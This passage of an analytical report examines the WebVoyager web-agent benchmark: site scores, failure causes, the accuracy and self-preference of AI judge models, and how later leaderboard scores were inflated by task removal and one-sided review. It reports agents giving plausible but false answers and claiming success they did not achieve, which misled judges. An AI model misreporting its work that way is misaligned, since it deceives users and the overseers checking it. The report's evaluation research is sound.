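| GitHub | 48.8% | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Wolfram Alpha | 52.2% | 58.7% | 63.0% |
| BBC News | 9.5% | 45.2% | 61.9% |
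| Google Flights | 2.4% | 7.1% | 59.5% |
| Amazon | 17.1% | 31.7% | 58.5% |
| Allrecipes | 11.1% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| ArXiv | 14.0% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Hugging Face | 37.2% | 20.9% | 44.2% |
| Booking | 22.7% | 2.3% | 43.2% |
| ESPN | 31.8% | 36.4% | 38.6% |
| All tasks | 30.8% | 40.1% | 59.1% |

Each site has just over 40 tasks, so each site's score has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the difference between two sites has a margin of about 20. The gap between Google Search and ESPN is too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain most of the ranking of the sites between them.

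Screenshots helped far more on some sites than on others. The WebVoyager agent completed 122 more tasks than the text-only agent, and 61 of those were on Google Flights, Coursera and Booking. The WebVoyager paper notes that sites like Booking and Google Flights have calendars and other complicated controls, which become long, confusing text in an accessibility tree. On Allrecipes, GitHub, ESPN, Cambridge Dictionary and Wolfram Alpha, where much of the content is text, the two agents scored about the same.

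Memory may account for some of the gap between the agent with screenshots and the text-only agent. In the sample settings that come with the code, the agent with screenshots keeps its last three observations, while the text-only agent keeps one. GPT-4 (All Tools) scored 30.8%. It mostly read pages that Bing fetched for it, and it could not search, click or sort on sites such as Apple, Amazon and BBC News. Its score therefore shows how many of the tasks an assistant could complete without really operating the websites.

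### Why the agent failed

The WebVoyager paper assigns a main cause to each failure in a sample of 300 tasks. In the first version of the test, reviewers judged 133 of the 300 runs to be failures, and the published percentages for each cause match that total exactly.

| Main cause | Share of failures | Number out of 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck navigation | 44.4% | 59 |
| Visual grounding | 24.8% | 33 |
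| Hallucination | 21.8% | 29 |
| Prompt misalignment | 9.0% | 12 |

Stuck navigation means the agent ran out of steps. In one case it had to find a well-reviewed beef Wellington recipe and list the ingredients, but it could not decide whether to scroll up or down. In others it kept browsing irrelevant search results instead of improving the query. The software also removed old screenshots, which made this worse because the agent tended to repeat mistakes it could no longer see.

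These 59 runs are about 20% of the sample, so the 15-step limit strongly affects the score. A higher limit would not make all of them succeed, because an agent that scrolls up and down without a plan can keep doing so for a long time.

In a typical grounding failure on Google Flights, the agent selected December 22 instead of January 22 as the flight date, and later tried but failed to correct it. Calendars were a particular problem because the agent sometimes mistook a day of the month for the number of a box.

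Hallucination here covers answers that look right but are wrong or incomplete. A task on Coursera asked how many quizzes a course had, and the agent gave the number for the first module only. When asked for the cheapest product, it might name a cheap one already visible instead of sorting the list first. Prompt misalignment means the agent did not follow its instructions. Sometimes it produced a thought but no action. Other times it gave up early. In one case, it reported the number of teams in Scotland's top soccer league but said that finding the start time of a match would require further interaction with the site.

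The 29 hallucinations are probably the worst failures for a user, because nothing in the answer reveals the problem. They are also the hardest for a reviewer to catch.

### The GPT-4V judge

Even at a minute per task, reviewing 643 runs takes a person more than ten hours, and every new agent needs another review. Hongliang He and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-4V could do the reviewing. The judge model receives the task, the agent's answer and some or all of the screenshots, but not the reference answer. It replies "SUCCESS" or "NOT SUCCESS" with an explanation.

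WebVoyager compared the automated judge's verdicts with people's verdicts on 300 runs. The judge agreed with people on 75.3% of the runs when it saw only the last screenshot, and on 85.3% when it saw all the screenshots.

An agreement rate is hard to interpret by itself, because two reviewers who guessed at random would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

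Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer says "success". People passed 167 of the 300 runs, or 55.7%, and the judge with all the screenshots passed 175, or 58.3%. By chance, both would pass a run 0.557 × 0.583 of the time and both would fail it 0.443 × 0.417 of the time, which adds up to about 0.51. So

κ = (0.853 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.70

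The judge disagreed with people on 44 runs and passed 8 more runs than they did, so it must have passed 26 runs that people failed and failed 18 that people passed. The last two columns of the table give these two counts for each number of screenshots.

| Screenshots shown | Agreement | Kappa | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 75.3% | 0.51 | 25 | 49 |
| Last two | 79.7% | 0.59 | 30 | 31 |
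| Last three | 81.3% | 0.62 | 26 | 30 |
| All | 85.3% | 0.70 | 26 | 18 |

Extra screenshots made the judge much less likely to reject a successful run, but it passed about one in five of the 133 runs that people had marked as failures, no matter how many screenshots it received.

The judge's instructions may be part of the reason. They tell the judge to trust the screenshot if it contradicts the answer, but to "choose to believe the content" if the answer contains something that no screenshot shows. The second rule avoids penalizing an agent whose evidence is just outside the captured part of a page, but it also allows the judge to accept invented details that no screenshot contradicts.

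If these error rates were the same for every agent, the judge would underrate strong agents and overrate weak ones. An agent that completed 30% of the tasks would score about 40%, and a perfect agent would score only 89%, because the judge wrongly fails 18 of every 167 successes. Error rates probably do vary between agents, since a better agent leaves clearer evidence. Still, a score above 95% is hard to reconcile with this judge as He and colleagues first tested it, so it matters who or what judged the tasks behind any such score.

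He et al. note that GPT-4V's kappa of 0.70 equals the agreement among their three human reviewers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the human figure measures agreement between individual reviewers before they discussed their verdicts, whereas GPT-4V's measures agreement with the consensus they reached afterwards. A single reviewer might well agree with that consensus more often than GPT-4V did.

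On the full set of tasks, the judge gave the WebVoyager agent 57.1%, close to the 59.1% from human reviewers. The judge's scores for individual sites were less reliable, with larger errors that partly canceled out in the total. People gave the agent 73.8% on Coursera and the judge gave it 57.9%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, people gave it 44.2% and the judge gave it 55.8%. Later tests of judge models on other agents produced less favorable results.

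### The best agent depends on the judge

Hongliang He and colleagues also built versions of the agent on two newer models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used these two models and the original one as judges. Each column of the table gives the three judges' scores for the same set of runs.

| Judge | Agent built on GPT-4V | Agent built on Claude 3 Opus | Agent built on GPT-4o |
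|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.1% | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.1% | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 55.4% | 64.1% |

Each of the three judges gave its highest score to the agent built on the same model. With GPT-4V and GPT-4o as judges, that agent led the runner-up by less than two points, which means little. Claude 3 Opus scored its own agent 6.5 points above the runner-up, but the other two judges ranked that agent last.

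GPT-4o scored every agent higher than GPT-4V did, which roughly fits a generally lenient judge. Claude 3 Opus scored the Claude agent 8.8 points higher than GPT-4V did but the other two agents lower, so general leniency doesn't explain its scores. It also agreed least with human verdicts, with a kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4V and 0.72 for GPT-4o.

He and colleagues describe this as a bias of the models toward their own results. Blind spots shared by agent and judge could produce the same pattern. On Google Flights, the GPT-4o agent often failed to select the "one way" option, apparently because it treated a departure date alone as enough. A judge built on GPT-4o could make the same mistake and pass the run. Human verdicts on all three agents would show how far off each judge was, but He and colleagues published them only for the GPT-4V agent and the two alternatives. It is therefore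 unclear whether the Claude agent completed closer to 53% or 62% of the tasks.

In either case, a developer who builds an agent and a judge on the same model risks an inflated score.

### What the 59.1% covers

The score covers mostly short look-up tasks on well-known sites that don't require an account. An agent gets the same credit for finding an answer in fifteen steps as in three.

The 59.1% score also doesn't show how many of the completed tasks the agent would complete again. The paper's tables give small ranges next to some scores, such as 57.1% ± 0.2, but these measure variation in the judging, not in the agent's performance, because He et al. judged the same runs three times. The agent itself ran at a temperature of 1, which makes a model's choices vary, and according to the project's documentation, even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee the same results twice.

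A small additional test shows how much the score depends on the choice of tasks. He and colleagues ran the agent on 50 tasks that SeeAct's developers had used on live sites, a smaller set than the 90 on which SeeAct scored 37.8%. The WebVoyager agent completed 30% of the 50 and the best autonomous version of SeeAct completed 26%, but a difference of two tasks is far too small to establish which agent was better. It is more informative to compare the WebVoyager agent's 30% on these tasks with its 59.1% on the tasks its own developers assembled, a gap of 29 points with a margin of error of about 13.

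By March 2026, the highest WebVoyager scores were far above this starting point, and Steel.dev's leaderboard listed one of 98.5%. However, a later audit, *Emergence WebVoyager*, found that some tasks were ambiguous and that testers ran them in different ways, so the two scores may not come from quite the same test.

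## How far judge models agree with people

Most live tests rely on judge models because coded checks break when sites change and human review takes hours. He and colleagues reported that WebVoyager's judging method agreed with people 85.3% of the time on runs by their own agent. When other researchers tried the method on newer agents, it agreed with people much less often.

### How a judge's errors change a score

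An agreement rate doesn't show how far a judge's errors move an agent's score, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent really completed, FN the share of successful runs that the judge fails, and FP the share of failed runs that it passes. Then

measured success = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP

The first term counts the successes that the judge recognizes, and the second counts the failures that it passes by mistake.

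Suppose an agent completes 30% of its tasks, and the judge agrees with people on 74% of the runs and is wrong on the other 26%. If every error is a false positive, the judge passes about 37% of the failed runs (0.26 ÷ 0.70), and the measured score is 30% + 26% = 56%, nearly double the true figure. If every error were a false negative, the measured score would be 4%, and if the errors were evenly split, it would be the correct 30%.

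The formula also shows what happens when a judge compares two agents, A and B. If its error rates are the same for both, then

measured difference = (p_A − p_B)(1 − FN − FP)

In its original test, WebVoyager's judge marked about 11% of successful runs as failures and about 20% of failed runs as successes. If those rates applied equally to two agents whose true success rates differed by 10 points, the judge would show a difference of about 7 points. If the error rates differ between the agents, the judge can also exaggerate the difference or reverse it.

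### What misleads a judge

WebVoyager's judge reads the agent's final answer, and Xue and colleagues found that invented details in these answers often led it to pass failed runs. In one run, the agent Browser Use had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. It said the cars it listed were near Kentwood, but one was in Wisconsin and another in California.

An agent's written reasoning can mislead a judge in the same way. Lù and Kazemnejad describe a task in which an agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened an item in the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted the claim. In another case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent correctly reported that it had put the cereal in the cart, but the judge described this as a purchase and passed the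 run.

Other errors come from the choice of screenshots. A judge called Autonomous Evaluation receives only the last one, so it can't always tell whether the agent set a filter correctly several pages earlier. WebVoyager's judge receives all of them, which can be too many for a model to examine at once. Xue and colleagues found that both judges agreed with people much less on Operator's longer runs than on its shorter ones.

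Xue and colleagues tested the judges on six agents, using the 300 live tasks of Online-Mind2Web. At least two people labeled each run, and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers could test WebVoyager's judge on only five of the agents, because SeeAct does not give a final answer. That judge's average agreement with people was 73.9% using GPT-4o and 78.7% using o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

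These averages look worse next to a simple baseline. If people fail 70% of an agent's runs, a judge that fails every run will agree with them 70% of the time. The second column of the table gives this baseline for each agent, using whichever verdict was more common.

| Agent | Same verdict every time | WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | WebVoyager's judge, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 72.0% | 75.3% | 80.3% |
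| Browser Use | 70.0% | 71.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 71.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 72.0% | 74.3% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% |

For the first three agents, the GPT-4o version was at most 3.3 points better than the baseline, a judge that fails every attempt. It correctly passed some successful attempts, but wrongly passed nearly as many failed ones.

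### WebJudge

Xue and colleagues designed their own judge, WebJudge, to avoid these problems. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, such as a location and a minimum rating. It may not add requirements that the task does not state.
2. A model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. Only screenshots that score 3 or higher go on to the next step.
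3. A model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

WebJudge does not receive the agent's final answer, so false claims in the answer can't affect its verdict, but it also can't detect when an agent finds the right page and then reports the wrong fact. Its instructions for Online-Mind2Web are strict about filters. If the user wants something under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, the run fails, even though everything on the list meets the request.

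| Version | Average agreement | Average gap to human success rate | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 7.8 points | Too high for all six agents |
| o4-mini | 85.7% | 3.8 points | Too low for all six agents |
| WebJudge-7B | 87.0% | 3.9 points | Too low for all six agents |

WebJudge-7B uses a small trained model to select the screenshots and a larger one for the other steps. Xue and colleagues trained it on runs by three of the six agents. Its agreement with people averaged 88.0% for those three and 86.0% for the others, so it transferred fairly well to agents outside its training data. WebJudge's agreement also stayed relatively high on Operator runs of up to 80 steps.

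A small average gap can still distort a comparison. Human reviewers put Operator 5 points ahead of Claude Computer Use 3.7. The three versions of WebJudge put it 10 to 12 points ahead, although they judged the same runs. The published percentages for the o4-mini version show how this happened:

| | Claude Computer Use 3.7 | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Successes according to people | 169 | 184 |
| Successes wrongly failed | 40 | 29 |
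| Failures wrongly passed | 13 | 20 |
| Successes according to WebJudge | 142 | 175 |

WebJudge marked 24% of Claude's successes as failures, compared with 16% of Operator's, and it also passed more of Operator's failures than Claude's. As a result, Operator's lead grew from 15 tasks (5 points) under human grading to 33 tasks (11 points) under WebJudge. The margin of error for a difference on 300 tasks is about 8 points, so Operator appears to be the better agent under WebJudge's grading, but the human result is too close to tell.

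### Precision and recall

Lù and Kazemnejad's AgentRewardBench tests judges on a wider range of tasks. Its runs come from agents built on four models, working on five benchmarks that include shopping, forums and office software. Six experts labeled the runs. A second expert also labeled one agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

Lù and Kazemnejad tested 12 judges for precision, the share of the runs a judge passed that were really successful, and recall, the share of successful runs that it passed. None had a precision above 70%. The best, GPT-4o reading an accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. Giving a judge more information did not always help. One built on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with only the final screenshot and 62.1% when it also received the accessibility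 tree.

The benchmarks' own coded checks had the opposite weakness, with a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. In one WebArena task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the check failed the run because it accepted only the park's name.

When Xue and colleagues later ran WebJudge on these trajectories, the o4-mini version had a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 47.8%, much like a coded check. The GPT-4o version was more balanced, with a precision of 73.7% and a recall of 71.2%.

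Both kinds of error can change a ranking. On the WebArena tasks, experts passed 42.3% of the runs by an agent built on GPT-4o and 33.3% of those by an agent built on the open model Qwen2.5-VL. The coded checks put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, by 29.5% to 25.6%, and so did the GPT-4o judge, by 52.6% to 50.0%. All three methods scored the same runs, so differences in the tasks cannot explain the reversal.

A judge's precision depends on how often agents succeed, so a precision of 70% on these tasks doesn't mean that 30% of the successes reported on WebVoyager are false. A judge that errs on 10% of successes and 10% of failures has a precision of 69% if agents complete 20% of the tasks, and 99% if they complete 90%. The error rates FN and FP are therefore a better guide to how a judge will do on another test, though they can also differ between tests.

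### Stricter verifiers in 2026

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, measured these error rates for several judges, including their own, the Universal Verifier. The verifier writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so the agent's actions can't influence them. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the few most relevant to each. It also checks for side effects the user didn't request, such as an item left in a shopping cart when the user only wanted to compare shipping costs.

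The team, from Microsoft and the browser company Browserbase, tested the judges on runs by a single agent, Microsoft's Fara-7B. In-house experts labeled 140 runs, and outside annotators hired through Browserbase labeled another 106, on Online-Mind2Web tasks. FN and FP in the table are measured against these labels.

| Judge | Model | FN, 140 runs | FP, 140 runs | FN, 106 runs | FP, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
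| WebVoyager's | GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 12% | 60% |
| WebVoyager's | GPT-5.2 | 44% | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 33% | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 57% | 7% | 29% | 26% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 32% | 1% | 31% | 8% |

With a newer model, the older judges became stricter but also rejected more real successes. The Universal Verifier rarely passed a failed run, though it still rejected almost a third of the successes. The 106 runs are a better test of it than the 140, which its designer had used to improve it over 32 experiments. It agreed with people on 88% of the 106. The error rates imply that people passed only about 17% of those runs, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with them about 83% of the time.

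Rosset and colleagues also re-scored two agents' WebVoyager runs. WebVoyager's own judge gave 90.6% to an agent built on GPT-5 and 74.6% to Fara-7B, whereas the Universal Verifier gave them 71.0% and 37.9%. The gap between the agents was therefore 16 points under the more lenient judge and 33 under the verifier. The verifier's figures aren't the true success rates either. If it always rejected 31% of successes, the rate estimated from Fara-7B's runs, even a perfect agent would score only 69%, less than the GPT-5 agent's 71.0%. Either that estimate is too high, or the verifier rejects a smaller share of a stronger agent's successes. Either way, error rates from one agent are a poor basis for correcting another's score.

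Human verdicts are not fully reliable either. Two annotators disagreed on the outcome of 22 of the 106 runs. After seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, annotators changed about one in six of their verdicts, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator had passed the run because the agent set the right filters, but the results showed a cheaper car. Some annotators may have deferred to a confidently worded explanation, though in cases like this one the verifier was right. Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 of AgentRewardBench's human-labeled successes and considered 8 of them failures.

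### NavEval and its 97%

NavEval, a judge developed mainly at the Chinese company Mininglamp and presented in *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026), has the highest reported agreement with people. It reads the task, the agent's actions, the final screenshot and the network requests that the browser sends to the website. When an agent searches or sets a filter, the request can contain the exact search terms and values, which may not be visible in any screenshot. A program removes irrelevant requests before the model sees the rest.

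NavEval agreed with people on 97.0% of runs on Online-Mind2Web, but the test covered only SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser-Use, three older agents that complete about 30% of the tasks. It left out Operator and the Claude agents, whose runs were harder for most versions of WebJudge to judge. Dong and colleagues compare the 97.0% with agreement rates for other judges, and those rates are identical to the ones Xue and colleagues had published. NavEval needs network records that the other judges do not use, so its figure and theirs may come from different runs. The 97.0% is well above the 79% agreement between Browserbase's two annotators on tasks from the same benchmark. The runs in NavEval's test may have been easier to judge, or its reviewers may have followed more precise rules.

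The results on WebRetriever, Dong and colleagues' own benchmark of 1,550 tasks on 800 websites, are more informative because the human reviewers had no part in developing NavEval and did not see its verdicts. NavEval agreed with the reviewers on 91.2% of runs by five agents, including computer-use agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5. WebJudge, running on the same Claude model as NavEval, reached 81.0%, and WebVoyager's judge reached 77.1%. Without the program that filters the requests, NavEval still reached 87.8%, so most of its advantage seems to come from the requests themselves.

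An agent's failure rate also affects how much a high agreement rate shows. People judged 9% to 17% of SeeAct's runs successful, depending on whether the agent received written instructions for the website. A judge that marked every run a failure would have agreed with them at least 83% of the time, and NavEval agreed 92.2% of the time. The Gemini agent succeeded on 37% to 45% of its tasks, so always marking failure would have matched people's verdicts at most 63% of the time, far below NavEval's 91.4%.

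NavEval scored every agent 1.3 to 4.9 points too high, but it ranked all six agents with published success rates in the same order as people did. For any two agents tested on the same tasks, the difference between their NavEval scores was within about 3 points of the difference between their scores from people. These results are better evidence for using NavEval to compare agents than the 97.0%.

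### Verifiers that can decline to answer

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that gathers its own evidence after an agent has finished. It can open files and query databases in a sandbox to check whether an edit was saved. It can use the agent's claim that the task is complete to guide its search, but not as proof. If the evidence is inconclusive, the verifier abstains.

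A team from Google and the University of Hong Kong compared VeriCUA with a simple judge model in three sandboxes: AndroidWorld for phones, OSWorld for desktops and ScienceBoard for scientific software.

| Sandbox | FP, simple judge | FP, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
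| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

These tests scored judges against each sandbox's coded check. That check can mark a successful run as failed, so some of VeriCUA's apparent errors may be correct verdicts. All the judges and agents in the main comparison used the same Gemini model.

A verifier can't inspect the database behind a public website, so on live tests VeriCUA would have to work from recordings, where its advantage is smaller. On recorded WebArena runs it was right 82.7% of the time, against 81.3% for the best alternative, and it had to fall back on a simple initial judgment in 23% of them. On *OSReward* (2026), a multi-platform set of recordings each judged by three independent annotators, it reached 87.2% overall but only 70.4% on the hardest recordings. *AJ-Bench* (2026) provides a separate test for judges that collect evidence themselves.

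### Can a judge separate two close systems?

Each judge's most favorable figures tend to come from its own developers. Other groups have since tested the two older judges and found lower agreement. WebVoyager's judge fell from 85.3% in the original test to 73.9% in Xue and colleagues' test, and to 67% and 48% on Rosset and colleagues' two sets of runs. The o4-mini version of WebJudge fell from 85.7% to 72% and 64% on those same two sets, and to 75.1% on WebRetriever. These groups were promoting their own judges, but they also used different agents and tasks, as anyone applying an existing judge to a new system would. The figures for the Universal Verifier, NavEval and VeriCUA come from the teams that built them.

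If a judge disagrees with people on 15% of each agent's runs, it could shift the difference between two agents by up to 30 points, if all its errors favored one and counted against the other. With 3% disagreement, the limit is 6 points. Actual shifts are usually much smaller, such as the 5 to 7 points that WebJudge added to Operator's lead. But a shift of that size can still create or hide a difference of a few points.

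A tester can reduce the problem by having people check a random sample of each agent's runs and correcting the score by the average error. Each checked run counts as +1 if the judge wrongly passed it, −1 if the judge wrongly failed it, and 0 otherwise. If the judge and the people disagree on a share d of the runs, the standard error of the correction from n checked runs is at most

√(d/n)

If people check 100 runs and disagree with the judge on 15% of them, the standard error is at most 3.9 points and the 95% margin of error is at most 7.6 points. With 3% disagreement, the margin is at most 3.4 points. For the difference between two agents, each with its own 100 checked runs, the margin is at most 10.7 points at 15% disagreement and 4.8 points at 3%. These margins don't include the uncertainty from the limited number of tasks.

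## WebVoyager scores since 2024 and the audits of them

The original WebVoyager agent completed 59.1% of the test's 643 tasks in early 2024. That July, Emergence AI, a company that builds web agents, reported 73.2% for its Agent-E. By June 2026 the highest score on Steel.dev's leaderboard was 99.19%. Nearly all of these figures come from the agents' developers, who also chose which tasks to run and how to judge the results.

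The table lists the main ones. Its details come from several developers' reports, Steel.dev and *Emergence WebVoyager*, Emergence AI's March 2026 audit. A dash marks a detail that Steel.dev and the audit leave out. The last column shows the worst case, which is the share of all 643 tasks that the agent would have completed if it had failed every task its developer removed.

| Agent | Date | Score | Tasks | Judge | If it had failed all removed tasks |
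|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E (Emergence AI) | July 2024 | 73.2% | 643 | One person per task | 73.2% |
| Kura | Nov. 2024 | 87.0% | 602 | — | 81.5% |
| Browser Use | Dec. 2024 | 89.1% | 588 | Model; people re-checked failures | 81.5% |
| Project Mariner (Google) | Dec. 2024 | 83.5%, or 90.5% with tree search | — | Majority of three people | — |
| Proxy (Convergence) | Jan. 2025 | 82% | 640 | Model; people re-checked everything | 81.6% |
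| Skyvern 2.0 | Jan. 2025 | 85.85% | 635 | Model | 84.8% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | Jan. 2025 | 87.0% | 608 | GPT-4o | 82.3% |
| Surfer-H (H Company) | June 2025 | 92.2% | — | — | — |
| Magnitude | July 2025 | 93.9% | — | — | — |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (Google) | Oct. 2025 | 88.9% | 559 | Majority of three people | 77.3% |
| Surfer 2 (H Company) | Oct. 2025 | 97.1% | — | — | — |
| Alumnium | Mar. 2026 | 98.5% | — | GPT-5 | — |
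| browser-control with Claude Fable 5 (Om Labs) | June 2026 | 99.19% | 615 | GPT-5.5 | 94.9% |
| Wuying-Browser-Agent-27B (Alibaba Cloud) | Aug. 2026 | 80.6% | 643 | Model | 80.6% |

Task removal could explain the differences among some of these agents. Kura, Browser Use, Proxy and Operator reported scores from 82% to 89.1% within three months of each other, but in the last column all four are between 81.5% and 82.3%. Task removal cannot explain the whole rise since early 2024, because browser-control would still score 94.9%.

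The order of the top three agents means little. Surfer 2 and browser-control are only 2 points apart, and Emergence AI's two reviewers disagreed on about 4% of the runs in its revised version of the test, even with written success criteria for every task.

### What changed in the agents

Training alone can raise a score a lot. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RMSWeb*, ran the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3-VL on 588 WebVoyager tasks, and it completed 51.1% of them. To make training data, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 attempt thousands of other tasks. After each attempt, software summarized what had gone wrong, and GPT-5.1 tried again using the summary. After training on the successful runs, Qwen3-VL scored 82.7%. A second stage of training, on about 4,500 single decisions where a good run and a bad run of the same task had diverged, raised its score to 86.4%.

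The scaffold, the tasks and the judge stayed the same, and Liu and colleagues ran every task three times. They also checked that no training task closely matched the wording of a test task. The 35-point rise is therefore good evidence that the agent improved. Some of the rise may reflect familiarity with the scaffold, since a run counted as a success only if the agent also declared the task finished.

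More capable general models also raise scores. Om Labs' browser-control scored 90.4% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 99.2% with Claude Fable 5, on 615 tasks each and with the same judge. The difference of 54 tasks is far more than chance would produce, though the comparison is imperfect because the Opus version ran with 47 edited prompts.

Developers also built more elaborate scaffolds. Skyvern says its agent rose from about 45% to 85.85% in two steps. The first version used a single prompt in a loop. When a user asked it to put an iPhone, a screen protector and a case in an Amazon cart, it could lose track and add three iPhones. Skyvern added a planner, which splits the request into smaller goals and records which ones are done, and the score rose to about 68.7%. But the agent sometimes clicked "add to cart" and moved on without checking that the click had worked. Skyvern then added a validator,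 which checks whether each goal was met and reports problems to the planner. Skyvern credits the validator with the remaining 17 points.

Agent-E provides a cleaner test of self-checking. A later version that checked its own work scored 81.2%, eight points above the original, and the margin of error for that difference is under 5 points. Both versions ran on all 643 tasks, and a person judged each result.

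Surfer 2 divides the work among four models. OpenAI's o3 plans, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses the actions, a small model called Holo1.5-7B handles grounding, and GPT-4.1 checks the result and can trigger a retry.

Some recent agents operate the browser through code. Alumnium uses the coding agent Claude Code to direct a small model that reads the page's accessibility tree, and browser-control lets Claude send commands to Chrome from a command line. Microsoft describes an agent that writes short programs with Playwright, a browser automation tool, and can chain many interactions in one step. Such a program could collect every price on a page without scrolling. One step by one of these agents may therefore accomplish as much as ten steps by the original WebVoyager agent, which makes step limits hard to compare.

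Agents built on the same model can score very differently. Published scores with Claude Sonnet 4 include 69.4% in a test by Browserbase, 80.5% in a study that used 12 of the 15 sites, and 93.9% for Magnitude.

### More steps and more attempts

Later developers allowed far more than WebVoyager's original 15 steps per task. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) gives a default maximum of 200 steps for the model behind Operator. Zunic's *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent* reports averages above 15 steps on nine of the fifteen sites, including 36.2 on Google Flights and 32.7 on Booking. Many of Browser Use's successful runs would probably have failed under the original limit.

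Some of the later improvement may therefore come from agents' ability to keep making progress over a long run, but the scores do not show how much.

The number of attempts also differs. OpenAI's 87% comes from one attempt per task. Surfer-H's 92.2% comes from a setup in which GPT-4o checks the agent's answer, gives feedback and allows up to ten attempts. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, its attempts are independent and the checker makes no mistakes, a second attempt raises the rate to

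0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 91%

Real attempts are not independent, because an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks, so the gain is usually smaller. Retries are a legitimate feature that benefits users, but they take time and cost money, and a score that includes them is not comparable with a single-attempt score. Tree search, which explores several possible sequences of actions, raised Project Mariner's score by seven points.

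Notte, another agent, scored 86.2% based on its own reports that it had finished. Its developers ran it eight times on just 30 of the tasks, and its success rate was 79.0% as graded by a judge model.

### Removed and reworded tasks

Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, which leaves 588 (Zunic's post gives 586). A score of 89.1% on 588 tasks is about 524 successes. If the agent would have failed all 55 of the others, its score on the full set is

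524 ÷ 643 = 81.5%

Zunic's examples of impossible tasks include some about Apple products whose prices the site no longer shows. The auditors at Emergence AI examined the removed tasks and concluded that many were difficult but possible. If the agent could have completed half of them, its score on the full set would be about 86%.

There is a strong case for removing tasks that can no longer be completed. Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents* cites a task that asks for a hotel in Chennai for the night of December 20, 2023. No agent can book a night that has passed, so failing this task is not evidence of a weak agent. Skyvern dropped a task that asked when Apple's Vision Pro headset would be released, because the headset was already on sale. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), the company moved dates into the future and removed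 the 84 tasks that were still infeasible. If all 84 really were impossible, a perfect agent would score only 86.9% on the original list, and the outdated tasks would hide real progress. For tasks like these, the worst case in the table is too pessimistic.

WebVoyager's creators have not maintained the task list, so each developer had to update it separately. OpenAI warned that, as a result, its score might not be directly comparable with earlier ones. Skyvern published its edits and a record of every run, and Browserbase released 3,772 runs that people had checked.

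There is still no agreement on who should decide that a task is impossible. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Convergence removed 3 tasks, Skyvern 8, OpenAI 35, Kura 41 and Browser Use 55. Websites did not change enough in three months to explain that range, so the developers must have applied different standards. A developer that looks for impossible tasks among its own agent's failures will also tend to remove some that are only hard for that agent. In May 2026 Mersault, a testing company, removed only 2 tasks and updated 101 outdated reference answers, which suggests that many of the earlier removals were avoidable. Emergence AI's auditors propose that developers use a shared task list, so that a task removed from it is removed for everyone, and that all earlier scores then be recalculated without that task.

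Browser Use later changed its practice. In a report on Online-Mind2Web, it criticizes companies that remove tasks they consider impossible and says it used all 300.

Rewording a task can also make it easier. One WebVoyager task asks for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating, which Skyvern changed to at least 4.5 stars. Few recipes have a perfect rating, so an agent may have to look through several pages of results to complete the original task.

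Even a new date can change a task's difficulty, because many calendars on travel sites show only a month or two at a time and the agent has to click forward to reach later dates. Agent-E's developers added eight months to the original dates, Browser Use's developers added a year, and many others did not describe their method.

### Checking only the failures

Zunic considered WebVoyager's judge model unreliable, so the Browser Use team let it answer "unknown" when it was unsure. People then reviewed the runs marked "unknown" or "failed" and corrected the verdicts. They did not review the runs marked as successes. This review could catch successes that the judge missed, but not failures that it marked as successes.

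Suppose an agent really completes 70% of its tasks, and the judge passes 20% of the failed runs and fails 10% of the successful ones. The judge's score for the agent is

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 69%

The two kinds of error nearly cancel. If people now correct only the verdicts of failure, they restore the 7 points of missed successes and keep the 6 points of false ones:

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 76%

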